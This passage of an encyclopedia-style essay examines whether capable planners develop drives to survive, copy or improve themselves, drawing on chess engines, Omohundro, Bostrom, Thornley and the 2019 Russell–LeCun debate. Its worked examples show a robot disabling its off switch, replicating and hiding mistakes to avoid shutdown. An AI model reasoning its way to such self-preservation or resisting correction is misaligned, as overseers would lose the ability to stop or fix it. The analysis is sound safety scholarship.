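# Does the Ability to Make Large Plans Bring a Will to Survive, Adapt or Reproduce?

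## Planning, goals and drives as seen in a chess program

A planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions by using a model of their effects. A route-finding program is a planner, and so is a person arranging a move to another city. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what happens when a planner becomes very good at planning across a wide range of subjects. Some expect it to start acting to keep itself running, improve itself or copy itself, whatever its makers built it for. Others hold that such behaviour comes from evolution, particular kinds of training or having a living body to look after, and not from skill at planning.

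Chess programs are a good first case. One beat the human world champion in 1997, and later programs are far stronger than human players, yet they show no sign of resisting when a user shuts them down. Their planning is also simple enough to follow by hand.

### From position to move

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the basic method for computer chess before any machine could run it well. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) defines a position by five pieces of information: where every piece stands, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (after enough of them, the game is a draw).

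The program lists the legal moves in the current position, usually about thirty, and works out the position that each would produce. The rules of chess serve as its model, and they predict each new position perfectly. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, the computer scientist Yann LeCun defines a "world model" in the same way, as something that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. Planning then means searching for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead to a desired state. Chess adds an opponent, so the program also needs a model of the opponent's replies. Shannon assumed that Black always replies with the move that is worst for White.

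Ideally the program would follow every line of play to its end. But Shannon put the number of lines at about 10¹²⁰, and calculated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to make its first move. So the program stops after a few moves and scores the positions it reaches. Shannon's rough formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with Black's pieces counting as negative. It subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The king was worth 200 points, so no other gain could make up for losing it.

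In Shannon's worked example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine individual scores in the table below are illustrative, but the values in the right-hand column are Shannon's.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, −2, 0 | −6 |

Move B can lead to the best outcome, a lead worth a queen, but only if Black blunders. The program assumes that Black will not, takes the lowest score in each row, and plays A, the move whose lowest score is highest. This procedure is called minimax. A deeper search adds more layers, alternates between White's best choice and Black's, and works backwards from the last layer to the first move. Shannon warned that the scores mean little in the middle of an exchange, when White may be a queen ahead for only one move, so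 a well-designed program keeps searching until the exchange is over.

Modern engines have replaced much of the handwork with neural networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program then plays out many simulated lines. At each step it favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to good estimates so far. It chooses the move to play based on how often it tried each one. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and its move probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move. Because the network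 directs the search towards promising lines, AlphaZero lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, then a conventional engine, while searching only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish has since adopted a learned network for its scoring. Its developers trained the network in version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions.

### Where the goal sits, and what the model leaves out

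A chess program's goal, in so far as it has one, is in its scoring. AlphaZero's scoring is based on three numbers: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rest of the program generates positions and compares scores. Reversing the goal from winning to losing therefore leaves the program's planning ability unchanged. If we multiply all nine scores in the table by −1 and run the same search again, the worst cases become −6, −9 and 0, and the program now plays C.

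None of Shannon's five pieces of information concerns the computer, so the position, the legal moves and the score are the same whether or not someone is about to pull the plug. The program also takes no account of the next game, since every line of play ends in checkmate or a draw and nothing later earns points. No legal move copies the program or edits its code. The program guards its king, which is worth 200 points, but the king has no connection with the machine.

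When Stockfish 19 receives an invalid position or command, it prints an error message and terminates its own process. The search plays no part in this and could not act to avoid it, because no branch of its tree represents the process ending.

Chess programs are indifferent to being shut down because they cannot represent their own shutdown. Another system might be able to represent it and still give it no weight. The indifference of chess programs is therefore weak evidence about how a planner that can represent its own shutdown would treat it.

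Planning on a larger scale can mean examining more possibilities, counting outcomes further into the future, or modeling more of the world. Faster computers have let chess engines examine far more positions than they could in Shannon's time. But an engine's horizon, the furthest point at which outcomes count for it, is still the end of the current game, and its model still covers only the board. Seventy years of progress in chess has therefore tested only the first kind of growth, and the other two matter most for this question.

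In engines with learned networks, the scoring rule does not fully explain the choice of move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's method, by reading off which move its network would have picked at each successive layer. In thousands of chess puzzles, the middle layers picked the winning move, typically a sacrifice, but the final output replaced it, usually with a quiet move. Yet in 97% of these cases, the network's own estimate of the result was better after the winning move than after the one it picked. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

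So training had left the network with a persistent tendency towards caution that the win-draw-loss score did not require in those positions. The finding applies to the network's choice of move without the full search, and the caution concerns the safety of kings and pieces, not of the computer. But it is a small, well-measured case of a learned tendency overriding a plan that the same system had already found, and it means that nobody can predict everything a trained system will pursue from the score its designers specified.

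### Can the goal reach outside the game?

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) uses the closed world of chess as the basis for a general argument against the reasoning of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. It is a post on the site of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project that Jan Broersen leads at Utrecht University. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized his reasoning as the idea that a robot built to play good chess should resist shutdown, since it plays no chess when it is off.

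The post's author replies that people define the space of possibilities a chess program searches, and that the program's goal has meaning only relative to that space. "Win" means reaching certain arrangements of pieces, and doesn't apply to power stations or grandmasters. The author therefore considers it confused to suggest that a chess program with enough computing power would begin to look for winning strategies outside chess, since more power would only let it search more chess positions. On this view, the same is true whether the program uses hand-written rules, neural networks or evolutionary techniques, because all of these are ways of finding good strategies inside the same space.

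The argument seems right for the programs it describes, but the author acknowledges a limit. An algorithm given actions that go beyond the game may well find the tactics that worry Omohundro. In the author's example, a military drone that can identify and kill combatants then learns chess, and nobody should be surprised if it kills its opponent. The author regards this as begging the question, since the dangerous options are in the search space only because someone put them there.

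That is a fair answer to the worry that chess software will start acting outside chess. It does not help much with planners whose search space includes the world from the start, which people are trying to build. LeCun says that all of his research effort now goes into learning predictive models of the world at a useful level of abstraction, and he lists treating patients and controlling robots and industrial processes among their uses. A model good enough to run a factory could easily include the computer that runs the planner, its power supply and the staff who can turn it off.

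The author doubts that a fully general search space would be manageable, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions, including concepts, time and experiences. But a planner does not need every detail. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels leave out detail so that they can predict further ahead, much as people forecast human behaviour without using chemistry. Whether or not this design succeeds, it shows why an infinite search space could still be usable.

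Still, a wide model only removes an obstacle to a planner interfering with its off switch. The planner could represent its own power cable in full but have no action that affects it, or it could have such an action but a scoring rule that gives the same score whether or not the cable is plugged in. The Utrecht argument fails to show that a world-modelling planner would leave its off switch alone, but that failure is no reason to think the planner would touch it.

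The post also questions whether programs have goals at all. Its author speaks of goals only from what philosophers call the intentional stance, describing a thing as if it had beliefs and aims because the description is useful. The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, complaining that stories of AI domination nearly always assume a unified agent with "goals" or "drives" like a human being's. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also asks why a very intelligent system could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it or wanting anything else. Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that the system has desires.

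For a single task, it is enough to use "goal" in the thin sense of an outcome that a system reliably steers towards. A chess engine that reliably steers towards checkmate threatens the opponent's king whether or not it wants anything. Doubt about whether a system really has a goal has more force when the system does many unrelated tasks, because it is unclear whether it pursues any one goal across all of them.

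### Final goals, instrumental goals and drives

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. AlphaZero's score counts only the result of the game, so capturing a rook is instrumental, and the program will sacrifice a rook if that improves the expected result. The distinction is slightly less clear in Shannon's formula, which awards 5 points for a rook as a proxy for how much a rook usually helps. A program that uses the formula and searches only a few moves ahead will capture a rook for those points even when the rook is bait.

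A drive, such as hunger, is a standing tendency to bring something about across many situations and tasks. Omohundro uses the word more loosely, for tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the word suggests an inner urge like those people feel and sometimes resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An instrumental goal should disappear once it stops helping, while a drive persists.

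Bostrom's paper is also the source of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent system might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi. The chess search that plans to lose is a small-scale example.

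Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis partly with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but the thesis does not depend on that view. Even if some goals are irrational, or some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at prediction and planning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to recognize the irrationality or grasp the facts. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that extremely intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines several objections to the wider theory, including ones based on moral realism and the untidiness of human motivation.

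Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting something picked at random from all possible goals.

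If the thesis is true, nobody can infer from a system's intelligence alone whether it will value its own survival.

### Surviving, changing and reproducing

Discussions of AI often conflate three drives. A system might act to keep itself running or intact (self-preservation), to change itself by improving its abilities or altering its goals, or to make working copies of itself. Any of these could be a final goal or an instrumental one, and having one does not imply having the others.

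The drives to survive, adapt and reproduce can conflict. A system that wanted to keep its present goals would have a reason to resist changes to them but welcome an upgrade that left them alone. Bostrom observes that software can move between machines or make exact copies of itself, so a program that cared about some result in the world might have little reason to protect one running copy, provided that another carried on with the same goal.

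A system can survive, adapt or reproduce without wanting to, so seeing that it has changed or multiplied doesn't show whether it was trying to. During training, AlphaZero's network changed over 700,000 steps, from random play to a level above any human's, and thousands of processors ran its latest version to generate games. In AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor in the game of Go, a newly trained version took over generating the next round of games whenever it won at least 55% of its games against the current version. The engineers' training procedure made all of these changes from outside the games. No position in the games represented the changes, and no move could have hastened or prevented them.

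### The case that intelligence supplies only means

The best-known sceptical answer comes from LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Zador and LeCun, 2019) defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which comes from somewhere else. The paper treats animal intelligence as a powerful adaptation that aids survival, like horns, claws or flight, but does not create a drive to dominate, just as horns do not. Machines did not evolve, so on this account they never acquired the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

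The argument is strong against the common science fiction idea that a computer will start to want things once it is intelligent enough. It fits the chess program and the orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom developed that thesis to warn that a very intelligent machine might have goals alien to human ones. It also reasonably leaves the burden of proof with anyone who expects a planner to fight for its existence, since they need to explain where that behaviour would come from.

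Zador and LeCun's animal examples are less persuasive. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance over access to mates. Orangutans live mostly alone. Among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. LeCun later repeated this point, according to The Decoder, remarking that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. These examples are decent evidence that intelligence and the desire to dominate vary separately among mammals. However, dominating others is different from staying in operation, and a system could protect its own running without any interest in rank.

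The comparison with horns also has a weakness, because a horn is one particular means, whereas planning is a search for means. A planner with a wide enough model could find that the goal it already has requires, among other things, that it be running when the time comes to act.

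## How a wish to stay running can follow from another goal

The best-known argument that a planner would protect itself, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. The example is the chess-playing robot mentioned earlier. Omohundro went through the reasoning in a conference talk that year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), and set it out again in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). It comes down to four premises:

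1. The system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Its goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players.
3. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games.
4. It can foresee this and do something to prevent it.

It follows that the robot will try to stop people from unplugging it. This conclusion does not depend on assuming that the robot feels fear or values its own existence.

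Omohundro means the first premise to cover any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its architecture, and supports it with a theorem from economics. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the theorem, an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximized expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to look for such weaknesses and remove them. Bostrom is more cautious, since an agent may have little reason to fix its inconsistencies if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them.

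Even if the theorem applies, it only requires the system's preferences to be consistent. A program could meet that requirement with preferences only about the current game. The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, which gives the robot a goal that, unlike AlphaZero's score, covers every game it might ever play. The fourth premise gives the robot a model that includes the roboticist and the power supply.

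Omohundro also concludes that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its scoring counts against murder. This conclusion needs a premise beyond the original four, that killing the roboticist would protect future games better than alternatives such as hiding or bargaining. In the 2016 restatement, Omohundro allows that the argument doesn't apply to a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

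### From one robot to almost any goal

Bostrom generalized the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom includes self-preservation for agents whose final goals extend some way into the future, because an agent that still exists later can often help achieve those goals.

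The slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He wrote in Scientific American that a machine's wish to preserve itself follows logically from having a purpose it can't achieve when dead, and is neither innate nor introduced by humans. Slides for a later talk by Russell set out the argument in three lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it's dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch.

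The third line follows from the first two only if there is some chance that someone will use the switch, and if disabling it is possible and worth the trouble. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the agent must know enough about the world to see that the coffee won't arrive if it is off. It also limits the claim to cases where nobody has taken measures to prevent the behaviour.

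In 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made a stronger claim in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* He says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving, "it will derive this goal." Intelligence might well be enough for an agent to realize that surviving would help, but the agent can still have no good reason to act on that.

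Gallow makes a similar point about Bostrom's thesis, in which Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful for them to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but he won't try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. Some people have replied that a superintelligent system would have to sacrifice little to pursue such things. He answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends partly on what the agent wants, which, according to the orthogonality thesis, nobody can infer from its intelligence.

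### What the robot stands to lose

A simple example shows how costs enter the argument. Suppose that a chess robot values each win equally, today and over the next 364 days. It plays ten games a day and wins 80% of them, so it expects eight wins a day. If someone unplugs it tonight and never plugs it back in, it loses

364 × 10 × 0.8 = 2,912 expected wins.

The robot can either play today's games or spend the day fitting a lock over its power socket. It would give up eight expected wins by fitting the lock. If the lock is certain to work, and *p* is the probability that someone would otherwise unplug the robot tonight, the lock saves 2,912 × *p* expected wins. Fitting it therefore increases the robot's expected wins when *p* is greater than 8/2,912, or about 0.27%. If the lock worked only half the time, the threshold would double to about 0.55%.

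The robot's skill at chess doesn't affect this threshold. A robot that won only 20% of its games would lose fewer wins if someone unplugged it, but it would also give up fewer wins by spending a day on the lock. The number of wins per day cancels out, so the threshold is one day's work divided by 364 days' play, or 0.27%. If only 30 days of play were at stake, it would be about 3.3%. So in this example, caring about a longer future makes self-protection more worthwhile, but being better at the task doesn't. Greater skill at planning would matter, though, because it would help the robot find a quicker or more reliable way to protect itself.

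### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the robot's goal covers only the current game. Unplugging it tonight, after the last game, wouldn't affect that goal, so the robot has no reason to fit the lock. But unplugging it in the middle of a game would interfere with the goal, so if a person reached for the plug then, the robot would gain by blocking the person's hand, provided it could do so without losing time on its chess clock. A short horizon limits how much the robot has reason to give up for protection, but it doesn't remove the incentive while the task is under way.

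If the robot has the full year again but its model leaves out the plug, the 2,912 wins are still at stake, but the robot cannot take them into account because it never considers a future in which it is off. Real chess programs are in this position, and *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero as another example. If an agent knows about its off switch and can disable it, whether the agent shuts down depends partly on what it wants.

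*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building in this blindness deliberately, with a constraint that prevents a system from treating its own existence as something that can vary when it reasons about how to reach a goal. The constraint may be hard to combine with practical work, because a robot that manages its own battery has to predict what happens when the power runs out, and the same prediction applies when someone shuts it off.

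The incentive also disappears once the task is finished. After the last game of the year, the robot has no more wins to protect. Bostrom noticed, however, that an agent asked to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking them forever, since each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. This happens only if further checks have no downside that the agent cares about. Even a small penalty for using electricity would eventually outweigh the shrinking benefit of each new check.

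An agent's goal can make speed matter more than safety. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to gather resources or improve its own mind, because either would only delay the milk. The chess robot would behave similarly if each day's wins counted half as much as those of the day before. The wins from the next 364 days would then be worth slightly less in total than today's eight, so the robot would go on playing even if it were certain that someone would unplug it tonight.

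However, impatience on that scale would make most systems much less useful. Thornley considers an agent that tries to discover facts and would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one. He proves that, under some standard assumptions about consistent preferences, this agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent would sacrifice more. Thornley's general result also covers patient agents that prefer being shut down, which would make sacrifices to bring that about.

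Finally, the robot might value obeying an order to stop. Suppose the roboticist has given the order and will certainly pull the plug tonight unless the robot fits the lock. Fitting it gains the robot 2,912 − 8 = 2,904 expected wins. The robot will obey if its scoring deducts 3,000 wins for disobeying, but it will fit the lock if the deduction is only 1,000.

A deduction for disobeying gives the robot a reason to keep the roboticist from issuing the order to stop, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. If the scoring rule instead awards 3,000 wins for obeying, the robot does better by being told to stop than by playing on, so it has a reason to provoke the order. Thornley discusses Stuart Armstrong's proposal to add a correcting term that always makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In the chess example, the robot would receive credit for the 2,912 wins it would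 otherwise have expected. Thornley considers the idea promising but notes that other researchers have found several ways such agents could still fail to shut down when people want them to.

For a planner to protect itself as a means to another goal, then, several things have to be true:

- It chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal.
- The goal depends on something that would happen after the shutdown.
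- Its model of the world includes itself and the possibility of being off.
- It can resist, at a cost smaller than the expected loss.
- Nothing else it values, such as obedience or other people's safety, outweighs the gain.

Omohundro's robot meets all of these conditions, while an ordinary chess program fails the second, third and fourth whenever the shutdown comes between games. How many possible goals would meet them all is a separate question.

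### People sent for coffee

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument gets intelligence wrong. When Quanta Magazine asked her about Hinton's statement, she replied that a person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or do everything possible to avoid being stopped. She added that nobody worries that Sora, a video generator, will try to avoid being shut off before it finishes a video. In her view, people imagine a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language so well.

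Mitchell is right about people, and her example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically leads to ruthless pursuit of a goal. But people sent for coffee have other things to do, care far more about their friends, time and freedom than about the coffee, and would get into serious trouble if they attacked whoever tried to stop them. The example therefore fails the last condition by a wide margin and is weak evidence about a system that cared only about the coffee.

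*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which one overriding goal determines everything else an agent pursues, arguing that such an agent is an unrealistic model of intelligence. In its view, having many values is essential to staying adaptable in an unpredictable world, rather than a flaw that a superintelligence would remove.

An agent with many values is less likely to take extreme measures, because they usually damage something else it cares about, but survival is no less useful to it. A person with children, a job and a half-finished novel has more reasons to stay alive than someone who wants only a cup of coffee. An AI system with many goals might also have many reasons to keep running, and whether any of its values would stop it from taking extreme measures to do so depends on which values it has.

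### Goals with limits built in

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay published by Human Progress in 2026, Boudry objects that engineers give machines a different kind of goal from those evolution gave animals. He points out that no chess engine resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate. Its goal applies only to one game, or perhaps one move, whereas animals have goals that persist across situations, and they had to stay alive to achieve nearly all of them.

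Boudry recommends giving future systems conditional, time-limited goals: a machine should do its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Designers could also cut the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown. He rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence, because a machine should be indifferent to shutdown by authorized people.

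Omohundro's argument also implies that the chess engine will be passive, since the engine cannot represent the off switch. Boudry's proposals for future systems are more useful, but they need to be specified carefully. Telling the chess robot to win games "only while running" changes nothing by itself, because the robot could never have won a game while switched off, and unplugging it still reduces its total wins. The instruction makes the robot indifferent to being switched off only if the scoring treats stopping early as no worse than continuing.

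A rule against resistance would work if the system understood and applied it as Boudry intends. In the example, the robot would then gain nothing by fitting the lock, but would gain at least today's wins by playing on. Thornley doubts that anyone can yet verify that a trained system has learned such a rule. Developers might penalize an agent for blocking access to its shutdown button until it reliably stopped doing so. But the agent could have learned to avoid only that action, and might still hide its behaviour, talk people out of pressing the button or build a decoy. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from resisting when the opportunity was much larger than any it met in training.

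In a discussion with readers on the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry offered another counterexample, an intelligent drone with orders to find a target and blow itself up, which he said had no instinct for self-preservation. A reader replied that the drone has to preserve itself until it reaches the target. Both points are consistent with self-preservation as an instrumental goal, since the drone would avoid gunfire on the way in order to destroy itself at the target. Boudry added that the drone wouldn't care if someone overruled its order and switched it off. That is true if accepting new orders is part of its goal, but a drone whose only goal was to hit the target would have a reason to ignore the new order.

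Boudry accepts that a system capable of taking over the world would need long-term planning and stable aims, and that it would be fair to say such a system had real goals. He denies that these aims come automatically with intelligence or a longer planning horizon. Readers cited experiments in which language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, but he attributes that behavior to role-play. Boudry and Omohundro therefore disagree mainly about which systems have the kind of goal the argument requires, rather than about what follows from having one.

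### The 2019 debate

LeCun and Russell argued about the same issue on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted a link to his article with Zador. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell began with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and sometimes earn rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has a small probability of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

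If the agent doesn't press the button, it gets the coffee with a probability slightly below 1. Pressing it removes the risk, so the best plan always includes pressing it. In the chess example, protection was worthwhile only if the danger exceeded 0.27%, but here any danger is enough, because Russell gave pressing the button no downside and gave the agent nothing else to value. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation" that nobody could answer.

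Zador questioned whether attacking humans would be the best plan. A less than all-powerful robot would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people had built to protect them, while an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared the attack to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is correct but hardly the natural solution.

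This objection is strong against Omohundro's prediction that the chess robot would become a killer, but weak against the claim that the robot would protect itself, since putting a force field around the off switch is self-protection. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them terrible objectives. He gave five reasons. The robot would have no reason to keep running once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would include safeguards in its objective and keep a way to add more when problems appeared. Even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

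The last two reasons are about defeating a machine that already resists, so they don't address whether it would resist. The first three describe ways to prevent the conditions for resistance. LeCun compared leaving out the safeguards to building cars without brakes. The comparison works if designers know in advance which safeguards they need and can install them reliably. His third reason allows for mistakes, but it depends on the machine letting people change its objective.

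Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of Facebook, which had once selected content to maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked there, replied that Facebook had stopped doing so when the bad effects became clear, and that this was how correction should work. Both had a point, but Facebook's recommendation system did nothing to prevent its own correction, so it was a much easier case than the one they were arguing about.

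LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do, citing the lack of dominance behaviour in orangutans. The chess robot example does not support this as a general rule. The strength of the robot's reason to guard its plug depends on how many wins are at stake, so it can be negligible on the last day of the year and very strong on the first.

LeCun's better argument was that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained systems on an objective beforehand, and the systems then carried out their tasks without referring to it. Russell's model instead assumes an agent that chooses its actions by their effect on its reward. In 2024, Thornley described leading laboratories as trying to create agents that pursue goals in the wider world, using web browsers and robot limbs. LeCun's distinction between training on an objective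 and acting on it still applies to those agents.

Russell's solution was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In slides for another talk, Russell (2019) describes a robot that is unsure whether its planned action would be good for a person. It can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting immediately has an expected value of +2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of +5. The robot therefore has a reason to let the person decide whether to switch it off. That reason weakens if the person often makes mistakes, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain that the action is good.

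The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the main question was whether people could handle gaps between a machine's objective and what they actually wanted. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. Bengio thought success was possible but far from certain.

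Bengio has since put more emphasis on self-preservation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several colleagues, says the main reason to expect AI agents to develop this goal is that it is useful for almost any other goal. The paper adds that people could supply the goal themselves. Someone who would be happy to see AI replace humanity might do so deliberately, and well-meaning people might do so because they wanted to interact with something more like a human.

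## Copying itself and changing itself as means to a goal

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to improve its own design. The last two predictions need their own arguments, because a robot can win at chess without copies of itself, and changing its own code could ruin its play as easily as improve it.

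### Copies as insurance

Omohundro gives two reasons for a planner to copy itself, and they lead to very different numbers of copies. The first is protection against damage, since losing one machine out of many matters less than losing the only one. The second is that several machines may achieve more than one.

Suppose a planner's goal requires at least one working machine at the end of the year, and each machine has a 0.9 chance of lasting that long. If failures are independent, two machines both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance that at least one survives is 0.99. A third machine raises it to 0.999. The second machine therefore adds an expected 9% of the goal's value, and the third adds 0.9%. If building and running a machine uses resources worth 1% of the goal's value, the planner has a reason to make the second but not the third.

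A planner has reason to make more copies of itself when conditions are more dangerous. If each machine had only a 0.5 chance of lasting the year, six would be worth having at the same cost, but a seventh would not. So if people hunted down its copies, a planner might have a reason to make a few more. Omohundro expects a planner to scatter its copies, because most damage is local. But scattering doesn't protect against a flaw in the code that all the copies share, or an order to switch them all off. If there is a 5% chance that something like this disables every copy, no number of copies can raise the planner's chance of survival above 95%.

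Having copies also gives the planner less reason to protect any particular machine. In the first example, saving a machine from certain destruction is worth 0.9 of the goal's value if it is the only one, and 0.009 if it is one of three. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself to leave the stronger one in control. Omohundro thinks copies would usually still protect themselves, because each would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. That seems less likely when the copies are identical programs that can inspect each other's code.

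### Copies as extra workers

The chess robot expects to win eight games a day. Suppose it can build a second robot in ten days, giving up 80 wins. The second robot then plays for the remaining 355 days of the year and wins 355 × 8 = 2,840 games, for a net gain of 2,760. A third robot would add almost as many. If every robot, including the copies, built another every ten days, there would be 1,024 after a hundred days.

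This growth helps only until time or available players run out. Robots built in the last ten days of the year could not make up for the resources used to build them, and once every good player was busy, another robot would add nothing. But the goal itself has no limit, since more wins are always better. A robot whose goal was to win a single game might build a spare machine, but it would have no use for a thousand.

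The calculation assumes that the second robot's wins count toward the first robot's goal. If the first robot's goal is to maximize only its own wins, a copy contributes nothing and competes with it for opponents and electricity. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that such self-referential goals are likely to be the default, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. A system that was rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little.

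Salib is right about rewards, but rewards alone don't determine which goal the system learns. If every paper clip that affected its reward was one it had made itself, the goals "make paper clips" and "have paper clips exist" would have earned it the same rewards. A system with the second goal would welcome a copy of itself, because the copy could make more paper clips.

Living things reproduce for neither of these reasons. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, describes reproduction as the terminal goal that all organisms share. This is a loose use of "goal", since most organisms have no idea of leaving descendants, and natural selection explains why they do it anyway. Still, a rabbit doesn't produce offspring as a means to some further task, whereas the chess robot's copies serve no purpose once the last game is over.

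Besides using materials, copying might attract people's attention. Suppose a third machine raised the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.999, but added a 1% chance that people would discover all the machines and switch them off. The planner's chance would then be 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989, slightly worse than with two machines. Copies that keep learning may also drift away from the original goal, and Salib notes that large groups, such as corporations and governments, often act in ways that diverge from their members' goals.

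Whether copying itself helps a planner also depends on the planner's other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Thorstad makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to copying. If a robot cared about both chess and other people's property, it would have to count breaking into their computers to copy itself as a loss.

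### Improving the means

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement is about changes that improve a planner's abilities without changing its goal. The planner spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs, so it should make improvements early.

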